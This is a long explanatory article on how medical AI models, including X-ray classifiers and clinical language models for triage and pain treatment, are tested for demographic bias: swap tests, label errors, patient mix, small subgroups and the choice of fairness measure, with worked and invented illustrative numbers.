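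Small gaps between groups can also be a sign of a weak model. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), several models that write radiology reports, including MedGemma, had small gaps but wrote much worse reports than the best models. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025), DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, had no significant gaps in one comparison but also had the lowest median score. Larger pretraining has made models more accurate and flexible, but there is little evidence so far that it makes their fairness carry over to another hospital.

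### What changes once a hospital uses the model

These studies all examine only the model's output, but patients' outcomes also depend on what happens before and after it. An editorial in The Lancet Digital Health argues that bias extends far beyond technical fairness metrics and that hospitals must also address the settings in which they use AI, as GMJ News reports in *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (2026). A 2026 review in the same journal (abstract reproduced on cancer.fr) found that fairness metrics for clinical prediction lack adequate clinical validation and that only 19 were developed explicitly for health care.

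In South Africa, a tuberculosis screening program that uses AI to read chest X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by the end of 2024, according to Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), an opinion piece by Rennie Naidoo. Naidoo warns that what looks like an objective assessment of need may instead reflect who can reach a clinic. The invented figures below show how large this effect could be when the model works equally well in two districts.

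| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 100 | 100 |
| Reach the mobile clinic | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged by the model (sensitivity 90%) | 72 | 36 |
| Return for the test that confirms the disease | 65 | 22 |

A fairness test on the X-rays would show no disparity, yet the program finds three times as many cases in district 1. If officials use confirmed cases to decide where to send the clinics next year, district 2 will seem to need them less. Equal sensitivity is also an optimistic assumption. *The Case for Local AI Development*, which concerns screening of former miners in southern Africa, warns that imported systems may have learned patterns specific to the places where their developers trained them, and that the resulting errors often fall unevenly across groups.

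Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes. In *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that this safeguard is largely symbolic, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning the output. Even an unhurried clinician sees patients one at a time, and a difference in error rates is visible only across many patients. A radiologist who doesn't know the patients' race could not notice that a model was missing more disease in Black patients.

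A model that starts out fair at one hospital can also become unfair there. If hospital 1 opens a ward like the one at hospital 2 and takes its portable machines there, the 18-point gap will appear without any change to the model. Researchers call gradual changes of this kind drift. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* mentions CheXstray, a tool that can help detect drift in medical imaging. But overall sensitivity would still be 75%, so the hospital would have to monitor men and women separately to notice the gap.

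Yang and colleagues recommended in 2024 that hospitals continuously monitor each group's results and clinical outcomes. They noted that the FDA did not require developers to test their models at outside hospitals, so much of the work falls to the hospitals that buy them. A large hospital may have enough patients to monitor each group, but one that sees 20 ill women a year could not distinguish a sensitivity of 66% from one of 75%. Runquist proposes tiered governance for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poorer patients. These hospitals would still need to pool results with similar hospitals or wait years for enough cases, and the scanners may have changed again by then.

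## Does curation work for medical language models?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text to produce more text. Hospitals are testing them for writing notes and for helping with diagnosis and triage, which means deciding which emergency patients need a doctor first. Like X-ray models, language models can learn disparities from their training data, but developers can't easily repair them in the same way.

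A curator can check or relabel each patient's record in an X-ray archive. The first stage of a language model's training uses what TechTarget calls "extensive portions of the internet". This text consists of articles, textbooks and forum posts rather than patient records, and developers seldom disclose exactly what it contains. A false belief about Black patients' pain would be scattered through sentences that nobody has listed, rather than recorded as a label that a curator could correct.

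Even a full copy of the original training text wouldn't be enough to predict how the model behaves. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its responses, and the user's instructions (the prompt) affect each answer. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports an experiment in which the frequency of race and sex differences depended on the style of prompt, although diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. Only the developer can filter the original text, so everyone else has to curate something smaller, such as the examples for later training or the cases in a test.

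### The counterfactual test

Because outsiders can't inspect the training data, they examine the model's answers instead. In a counterfactual test, researchers submit the same case twice and alter one descriptor, so that "a 47-year-old White male" becomes "a 47-year-old Black male". For a numerical answer, such as a pain score, the result is

shift = average of (answer to version B − answer to version A)

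This is impossible with human patients, because nobody can observe the same person with a different race. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that the design can show that the descriptor caused a difference, but not why the model responded to it.

Many models choose their words partly at random, so their decisions can change even when the prompt doesn't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit in which a clinical model changed its decision in 8.7% of repeats of an unchanged prompt, and in 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs. If swapping the patient's race changes 10% of a model's opioid decisions, race may therefore have had no effect. Researchers need to measure this random variation, or "noise floor", before attributing changes to race.

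The largest counterfactual test, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million responses, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Each case came in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models sent patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often, and offered CT and MRI scans more often to patients labelled high-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. Changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for one of the models, GPT-4o.

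Earlier studies are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, researchers found that four commercial models repeated debunked claims about physical differences between races, and a 2024 study found that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patient cases.

### What curated fine-tuning changed

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested whether training on selected medical cases makes a model steadier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 245 expert-written cases and about 117,000 machine-written ones. Each machine-written case was paired with the urgency level a nurse had assigned, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers then added one line about the patient or the circumstances to 352 real visits by children and checked whether the models assigned a different level. They prompted the models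 to ignore such information unless it directly affected clinical urgency.

The added line changed the level in an average of 16.02% of tests before fine-tuning and 5.27% afterwards.

| Line added to the record | Before: less urgent | Before: more urgent | After: less urgent | After: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
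| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Almost any extra line changed the original model's output, and "White" and "Black" had nearly the same effect, so fine-tuning had little racial disparity to remove. Fine-tuning made a much larger difference for housing. The net shift towards urgency (more urgent changes minus less urgent ones) differed by 31 percentage points between homeless and securely housed children before fine-tuning, and by 4 points afterwards.

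A model could also achieve this by ignoring all added details, so Aljohani and colleagues tested the models by adding real danger signs. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, while the original did so in 86%. Adding severe pain raised it in 90% of cases, up from 64% with the original.

Fine-tuning did not always help. When the added line described a busy night or weekend, the fine-tuned model lowered the urgency rating of 10.5% of the children, up from 7.1% before fine-tuning. Larger size and medical training did not ensure stable answers either. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, and MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google had trained for medicine, each changed their answers in 41% of tests.

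The fine-tuned model was also steady on 245 handbook-style cases from outside the hospital. But its training had included 245 handbook-style cases too, so this test was easy if the two sets overlap.

The main weakness is the nurses' labels. If nurses underestimated how ill some groups of children were, the fine-tuned model may have learned to do the same from other details in the notes. It would then assign the same level to both versions of a swapped case, and the test would not detect that this level was too low.

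### Newer models on an old set of cases

Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written cases, shows how much can change between generations of models. In the original tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the treatment of pain differed significantly between combinations of race and gender. Neither model had received the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and answer sensitive questions carefully.

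Young and Matthews used 50 of the same cases in November 2026. They presented each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, either stating this outright or signaling it only with a name. For a smaller set of cases, they took some names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. They compared every other version with the White man's, and tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which varied settings such as step-by-step reasoning.

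The models included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam 501B-A23B, an open model released in October 2026. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. Without that correction, about 69 would be expected to fall below the usual 5% significance cutoff by chance alone. On Q-Pain, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

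This is good evidence that these models did not rate pain differently by race or sex in these written cases. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because a smaller experiment with four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The commercial models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, so the result may not hold for later versions.

The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's race. The White man received the high dose of an opioid in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. If a hospital with mostly Black patients bought a model that rarely chose the high dose, and a hospital with mostly White patients bought one that usually did, treatment would differ by race even though each model passed its test.

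Results also depend on the question. MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions for testing the safety of medical models, includes 100 on whether a prediction stays the same when the patient's sex, race or ethnicity changes. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that sixteen models averaged 0.11 for race, and that none scored above 0.5. It does not name the model versions. Instructing the models to behave safely helped only a little.

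The low score is hard to interpret because half of those 100 questions asked for a prediction of health-care costs. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, actual costs were lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, so a model that predicts the same cost for both may be less accurate.

### Teams of models and the direction of a shift

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before making a decision, in the hope that they will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this removes bias, using 120 real emergency cases from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. Each team worked as follows:

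1. Five copies of one model read the case and independently choose an urgency level.
2. They see some or all of the others' answers and revise their own, twice.
3. Another copy, in the role of the senior doctor, reads the five final answers and decides.

The researchers made 20 teams by combining each of five open models (Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma 27B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B) with each of four arrangements that determined which team members could see which answers. Each team went through the cases three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the version marked Black than for the one marked White, and in the other three there was no difference.

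The shift was consistent in direction but small. When five copies of Qwen3-32B could all see one another's answers, they gave both versions the same urgency level in 331 of 360 comparisons. They rated the Black version more urgent in 23 and the White version more urgent in 6, an average difference of about a twentieth of a level. The 60 runs are not independent evidence, because they all used the same 120 cases, and a few borderline patients may account for much of the result.

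Late corrections did not work. Telling the final copy to disregard race, or removing the word from what it read, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the team members' numbers already contained the shift. Telling every copy to set stereotypes aside made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 teams. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain themselves, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

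They recommend giving each copy a different version of the patient, which they say reduces the disparity by 67% to 94% when all five can see one another's answers. This figure compares disagreement within the new team with differences in the old team's final decisions, so it isn't a like-for-like reduction. A simpler option is to leave race out from the beginning, which makes the two versions identical and the gap zero. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same. But this only removes the effect of stating the patient's race, which the rest of a real record may still reveal through proxy features.

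The shift may not have harmed anyone, and studies of human triage suggest it might help. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that in one study of more than five million emergency visits, Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive too low a priority. A model that gives Black patients more urgent care could partly compensate for this. In the team experiment, four of the five models tended to underestimate how urgent cases were, so their errors, measured against the urgency in the hospital's records, were slightly smaller for the Black version.

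Wang and colleagues still regard the shift as a harm. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient forward makes another wait, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. They also object in principle to care that depends on a patient's identity rather than their needs. Their objection is strong if the model moves people forward because of a label alone. Past under-triage affected particular patients whose illness nurses underestimated, and a general preference for Black patients is not a reliable way to identify such patients.

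Other details can justify a change. Aljohani and colleagues note that arrival by ambulance or a recent hospital stay may reflect how ill a child is. To judge any of these changes, researchers need to know which patients actually needed care sooner.

### Pairs of patients with known outcomes

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas designed a test around that information. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) and Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describe the procedure:

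1. From records at Stanford and the Boston hospital, choose two patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got much worse.
2. Ask a model which of them should go first.
3. Add one detail to the record of the patient who got worse.
4. Ask again, and count how often the model now puts the other patient first.

The researchers tested 18 kinds of added detail in 221,556 comparisons. Without these details, the three open models that UT Southwestern describes all picked the right patient at rates well above chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department worsened the choices of every model on every dataset, and reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed a correct choice in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status did not consistently worsen the models' choices.

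Suppose a detail changes a model's choice in 100 of the 1,000 pairs in an ordinary swap test. The test alone doesn't show whether those changes help or harm patients. If the outcomes show that 80 of the changes moved the sicker patient back and 20 moved the sicker patient forward, the detail has made a net 60 more of the sicker patients wait. A 50–50 split would suggest that the model is merely unstable.

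The researchers added details that may not have been true of the patients, so recorded outcomes cannot fully show whether a model prioritized those patients correctly. If real frequent visitors are less likely to get worse, a sensible model might give them lower priority on average and fail this test. Outcomes also depend on care. A patient may have recovered because doctors treated them quickly. The model also only had to choose between two people, which is simpler than ranking everyone in a full waiting room.

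The researchers also compared neutral with stigmatizing language, and the stigmatizing version did more damage in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Part of the effect may come from some examples differing in facts as well as tone. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes one who injected heroin that day. But recent injection carries a risk of overdose and infection, so it would be a poor reason to make someone wait.

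### What swap tests miss

A test that changes only the patient's stated race in a note can find no disparity even when the model treats Black patients worse, because the rest of the note may also reflect bias. According to *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025), doctors and nurses disproportionately use stigmatizing labels and expressions of doubt in notes about marginalized groups. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a single stigmatizing sentence shifted models' decisions towards less aggressive care, and more such language had a larger effect.

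Together, these two effects could produce a large disparity. Suppose a stigmatizing phrase appears in the notes of 25% of Black patients and 10% of White patients, and moves 8% of the people it describes down the queue (the figures are invented). Out of 1,000 patients in each group, 20 Black patients and 8 White patients would wait longer. A test that swaps "Black" for "White" would find no difference, because the phrase would remain in both versions. A hospital could remove such phrases before the model reads the notes, which is a form of curation, but someone would have to separate the insults from the facts about drug use that a doctor needs.

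Patients who type their own symptoms into a chatbot can reveal their background without stating it. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racially biased decisions from dialect alone, and a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. A model that passes a bias test using the word "Black" may therefore fail one using a name that suggests the patient is Black, or pass both and still fail when a patient writes in African American English. Spelling mistakes and everyday wording could also affect the answers, especially for people writing in a second language. MedGuard includes questions on both, but measuring a disparity between groups would require comparing text from real writers in each group.

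Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss the effects of combining them. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined sex and race together in emergency triage.

The hardest thing to test is what a patient leaves out. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026), a column on triage, argues that systems can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off". A typical test case gives a man and a woman the same full list of symptoms. In a real emergency department, the woman may not mention chest pain because she has none, and another patient may not mention drug use because he expects to be judged. If a note says only "just off", changing "woman" to "man" leaves it equally uninformative, and a model that sends both patients to the back of the queue would pass the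 test. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes plans to follow the Nature Medicine study with simulated multi-step conversations, which could test whether a model asks a question that would reveal the missing symptom.

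## How should tests be designed to find remaining disparities?

The usual way to look for a disparity is disaggregated evaluation, reporting a model's performance separately for each subgroup. The results can show a gap that doesn't exist or fail to show one that does. This can happen when the test labels are wrong, the subgroups contain different kinds of patients, a subgroup is too small, or the evaluators chose a measure that doesn't capture the harm.

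### Wrong labels in the test

A model that has learned a mistake from an archive's labels will score well on test labels that contain the same mistake. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "biased ruler" effect and measures it in models that outline objects in images.

For their main experiment, they used 30,000 photographs of faces instead of medical scans because they needed pictures with trustworthy outlines. They left the men's outlines alone, shrank the outlines for some of the women, and trained models on the result. They then scored each model against the altered outlines, which are all that a real developer would have, and against the originals. The score was intersection over union, which is the area inside both the model's outline and the reference outline divided by the area inside at least one of them. The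 table shows how many percentage points the women's scores fell below the men's.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the damaged outlines | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 17.0 |

The true gap had tripled, but someone who saw only the measured gap would conclude that the model had become slightly fairer. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the model probably still drew many women's faces correctly and lost points wherever the label was too small. With three quarters shrunk, it had probably learned to draw women's faces too small, which matched most of the labels.

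Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap, as they did in the breast MRI study. When Parikh and colleagues enlarged half of the women's outlines, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap 1.7. Developers therefore can't correct for label errors with a fixed allowance. The errors were artificial and the pictures were of faces, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to those in hospitals. But the same distortion can occur wherever training and test labels share a fault.

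Bernhardt and colleagues point out that wrong diagnostic labels can make a fair model look unfair. At the imaginary clinic, doctors missed 5 ill patients in subgroup A and 25 in subgroup B. A model that found 80% of ill patients in both subgroups would flag 4 of the missed patients in A and 20 in B. Because those patients are labelled healthy, the model would seem to raise far more false alarms in B.

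The remedy is a test set whose labels come from somewhere else. A test needs far fewer labels than training does, so a hospital can afford better ones. (Swap tests for language models avoid wrong labels by using none, but they can't reveal that both answers are wrong.)

| Reference standard | What it avoids | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Misjudgments by eye | Only patients whom doctors chose to biopsy have a result |
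| Death | Dependence on anyone's diagnosis | It also depends on later care, and it is too rare or too late for many diseases |
| Repeat reading by several experts | One reader's slips, and errors in text mining | Experts may share a blind spot, or the image may not show the disease |

Stanford's CheXpert archive includes a test set of 500 examinations that radiologists labelled by hand, according to Matsuo and colleagues. Radiologists who label a test set should not see the model's answers, which may influence their own.

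A team that can't afford a new test set can start by having experts relabel a random sample from each group. This may reveal many wrong labels. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report that a manual check of triage records from a German emergency department found that about 30% of the urgency labels were false. They accept that this limits what any evaluation on those records can establish.

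Parikh and colleagues also propose an automatic search for suspicious labels:

1. Divide the images into five parts, train a model on four and apply it to the fifth. Repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. Mark the places where the model is confident and the label disagrees.
3. Compare how often this happens in each group, and whether the labels tend to be too large or too small.

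In the face photographs, when the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines, the rate of suspected errors rose from 3% to 15% for women and stayed near 3% for men. When they shrank all of the women's outlines, the warning signs weakened because the model had learned the error. In a collection of 2,394 skin images with unaltered labels, the rate was 14% on lighter skin and 27% on darker skin. That gap could be due to worse labels or harder images, so the search is most useful for choosing which images experts should recheck first.

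### Different patients in each group

Even with correct labels, a higher score for one group doesn't prove that the model serves that group better. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which surgical patients at the University of Michigan will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after they leave hospital. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, and their records were less complete. For instance, 16% had no pain rating, compared with 11% of White patients. Yet the model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients.

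AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model can easily rank a patient at very high risk above one at very low risk, but it will often get the order wrong when two patients have similar risks. So AUC tends to be higher in a group with more patients at very high or very low risk. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 patients. In both, 20% have the outcome and every predicted risk is exactly right.

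| | Narrow spread of risk | Wide spread of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lower-risk patients | 15% risk (75 have the outcome) | 5% risk (25 have the outcome) |
| 500 higher-risk patients | 25% risk (125 have the outcome) | 35% risk (175 have the outcome) |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.73 |

In the Michigan data, Black patients varied more than White patients in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighborhood disadvantage. Some of that variation may come from unequal care or living conditions, so a group can have a higher AUC because of past disadvantage. Ladhania and colleagues point out that patients would be better off in a group whose risk is uniformly low, even though its AUC would be lower. The outcome may also be less accurate for Black patients because it counts filled prescriptions. Earlier research found that Black patients have worse access to opioids, so some who needed them may appear in the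 data as people who stopped taking them.

To test the explanation, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test set with the one or two White patients most similar in gender and model inputs. With one match each, the AUC for White patients rose from 0.86 to 0.88, narrowing the gap between the groups from about 0.07 to 0.05. With two, the AUC rose to 0.89 and the gap narrowed to 0.04. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but matching had discarded most of the White patients, which makes any difference harder to detect. Patient mix therefore explains part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. A second opioid model showed a similar pattern, with an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients before matching, though chance could explain that difference.

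Ladhania and colleagues recommend a matched comparison whenever evaluators report AUC by group. A gap that remains after matching needs another explanation, and they cite a study of kidney-injury models in which the gap between men and women remained.

Pfohl and colleagues propose weighting, which keeps every patient:

difference = (result in subgroup B) − (result in all patients, weighted to have B's mix)

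Suppose a model detects 90% of ill patients over 50 and 60% of younger ones in every subgroup. Younger people make up 40% of all ill patients but 70% of those in subgroup B, so sensitivity is 78% overall and 69% in B. If evaluators reweight the overall data so that younger people make up 70% of ill patients, as in B, overall sensitivity also becomes 69%, which shows that age accounts for the whole nine-point gap.

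This doesn't rule out a problem with the model. The model may do badly on younger patients because the archive held too few of them, in which case more data could help subgroup B most. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a weighted comparison can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from a real difference between patients, and that even a very bad model can pass. Weighting also can't make up for patients who are missing from the records unless evaluators make assumptions about why they are missing.

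Adjusting for the model's inputs removes a gap between groups only if people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group. Pfohl and colleagues made this adjustment on American census data. It explained racial differences better in predictions of income than in predictions of public health insurance coverage, where race carried information about the outcome that the other inputs did not.

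Evaluators should publish the performance gap between patient groups before and after adjustment. The unadjusted gap shows what happens to the patients who come to the hospital, and the adjusted gap helps evaluators find the cause.

### Small subgroups

A test on a small group can easily mislead by chance. If a model finds a share p of the n ill patients in a test, the 95% margin of error is roughly

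margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a measured sensitivity of 80%, this gives the following:

| Ill patients in the test | Margin of error (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 either way | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 8 either way | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 4 either way | 76% to 84% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients. Only patients with the condition count toward the total, so if 10% of a subgroup has it, the last row requires 4,000 people from that subgroup. Repeat X-rays of one person provide less information than the same number of X-rays from different people.

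Dividing patients by two characteristics at once makes the groups even smaller. Evaluators still need to do it, because results by race alone didn't show the heart-failure model's weakness in young Black patients. Very large archives help. Yang and colleagues had more than 25,000 X-rays each for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, so the 20-point gap they found between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

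Roller and colleagues examined a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of its flags that are correct as it finds more of the deaths. This area was 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. The gap in AUC was much smaller, with 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. Part of the precision-recall gap probably reflects prevalence, because the measure tends to fall when deaths are rarer, and 9% of Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients.

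The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the differences. The model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients. The difference between Hispanic and White patients was not significant, despite precision-recall figures of 0.77 and 0.62, because only about 3% of the patients were Hispanic. Evaluators should not report such an inconclusive result as evidence of equal performance.

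The more groups evaluators compare, the more false alarms they will get. If they run 20 independent comparisons on a fair model, each with the usual 5% cutoff for significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a disparity. Reporting only the gap between the best and worst groups has the same problem. If ten groups have 25 ill patients each and the model's true sensitivity is 80% in every group, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will still differ by about 25 percentage points on average. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, cite research showing that the usual estimates of such summary measures are biased.

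The standard remedy is to choose a few comparisons in advance and apply a stricter cutoff to them. Evaluators can still look at all the other groups, but they should test any gap they find there on new patients before believing it.

They can also get more out of scarce labels. An expert may need 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image, while the hospital has thousands of unlabelled images that the model has already scored. The method that Gao and Gronsbell propose, called Infairness, uses both:

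1. Experts label a random sample of patients.
2. Within each group, the evaluators fit a formula that predicts the expert's label from the model's score and other facts, such as age and type of insurance.
3. They use the formula to estimate how likely each unlabelled patient is to have the condition.
4. They calculate each group's sensitivity from those estimates.

The researchers applied the method to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, it reduced the variance of the measured gap between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, which makes the margin of error about a quarter narrower. They still found no significant difference between the groups.

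Estimating labels with too rigid a formula can give precise but wrong answers. In one simulation, an older method's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time, and less than 40% of the time when the researchers supplied more labels. Infairness avoided this problem, but it still needs a reasonable number of labelled patients in each group and can't correct labels that the experts got wrong.

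### Equal AUC and unequal misses

A test can have correct labels and plenty of patients and still use the wrong measure. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained one model on the Stanford archive and another on the Boston archive. For each model they set a single threshold, at which it flagged 20% of all patients without the condition. These are the results for fluid around the lungs:

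| | Stanford, White | Stanford, Black | Boston, White | Boston, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 71% | 84% | 79% |
| Ill patients missed | 23% | 29% | 16% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 16% | 22% | 15% |

At Stanford, the AUC was the same for Black and White patients, but among those with the condition, the model missed six more in every hundred Black patients than in every hundred White patients. In Boston, the AUC was higher for Black patients, but the model still missed their disease more often than it did White patients'.

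This is possible because a subgroup's AUC compares its ill members only with its own healthy members. If a model lowers every Black patient's score by the same small amount, their order stays the same, and so does the AUC. But some ill patients who were just above the threshold are now below it. So are some healthy patients, which fits the lower false positive rates. Glocker and colleagues say that most of the differences they found mean the models perform differently for some groups, not necessarily worse. With fluid around the lungs, though, a missed diagnosis usually matters more than an unnecessary second look.

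Evaluators should measure each group's false-positive and false-negative rates at the threshold the hospital will use, and check calibration in each group. AUC is useful for diagnosing the cause of a disparity. If AUC is equal across groups but sensitivity isn't, the model probably ranks patients about equally well within each group, and the disparity comes from where their scores fall relative to the threshold.

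### The underdiagnosis dispute

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that chest X-ray models miss more disease in disadvantaged groups. They trained models on each of the three large American archives and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total, and measured how often a model labeled a patient "no finding" when the patient's record listed a disease. If a hospital used such a model to decide whom doctors see first, those patients would go to the back of the queue. Disputes followed over labels, patient mix, sample size and the choice of measure.

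In the Boston archive, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the model underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than White women.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. The researchers took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because models that were simply less accurate for these groups would probably make more errors of both kinds. They suggested that the models had amplified a bias already present in doctors' diagnoses.

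The pattern did not hold in the NIH archive, where the rates were highest for men and for patients over 80, although the researchers had only 37 test images labeled "no finding" from patients over 80. The researchers calculated their margins of error by retraining each model five times and testing it on the same patients, so the margins don't account for the small number of patients in some groups.

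In one of two replies in 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues objected that a single threshold can produce unequal errors even if every label is correct. This would also explain why there were fewer false alarms, because a model tends to give members of a younger, healthier group "no finding" more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

Their second objection was that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had divided each archive at random, so the training and test labels shared the same faults. If doctors had underdiagnosed Black patients, the test labels were wrong and could not be used to measure how much disease the model missed. If the test labels were right, so were the training labels, and the model had no underdiagnosis to copy. The labels were noisy in any case. For "no finding", the text-mining program that produced the Stanford labels scored 0.76 against radiologists, on a scale where 1 is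 perfect.

The other reply, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), argued that evaluators need to account for confounding factors, which are differences between the groups that affect the results. For example, evaluators could mistake an effect of age for an effect of race or sex.

These objections weaken the explanation more than the finding. A model trained on correct labels can still miss more disease in one group, and the original paper argued that unequal underdiagnosis disadvantages a group even if it results from a difference in prevalence. But the paper also contains evidence for the critics. Among patients the models labelled "no finding", women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people, as one would expect if disease were less common in women and younger people.

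Glocker and colleagues tried to settle how much of the gap came from the mix of patients. Their method, test-set resampling, changes the test and leaves the model alone:

1. Draw images from the test set at random, and return each one so that it can come up again.
2. Control the draws so that every racial group has the same number of images, similar ages and the same share of patients with the disease.
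3. Apply the model to the new test set, again with one threshold for everybody.

| | White, original test | Black, original test | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients given "no finding", Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patients given "no finding", Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, Stanford | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
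| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, Boston | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling eliminated the gap for "no finding" at Stanford and shrank it from six points to one in Boston. The researchers also tested each model on the other archive and saw much the same gaps as before, which suggests that the gaps came mainly from the makeup of the test sets. Resampling did not change the gap for fluid around the lungs. The models still missed this condition more often in Black patients when the groups had similar ages and equal prevalence, and nobody has established why.

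The critics were largely right about the racial gap in "no finding", but their argument doesn't explain the disparity that remained. Glocker and colleagues studied race and sex, so their result doesn't show whether the critics are right about patients on Medicaid. They also didn't include Hispanic patients as a separate group.

Resampling to equalize recorded prevalence between groups keeps the same labels, so if doctors had missed more disease in Black patients, true prevalence would still be unequal. Resampling also adds no new patients, yet the 95% interval for the share of healthy Black patients at Stanford whom the model correctly gave "no finding" narrowed from 80% to 88% in the original test to 80% to 82% after resampling. The calculation apparently counted repeated copies as extra people, so the adjusted results look more certain than they are.

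If age explains the gap in Boston, a hospital would know to look at how the model handles younger people, but it would still send more ill Black patients to the back of the queue.

### A test plan for one model

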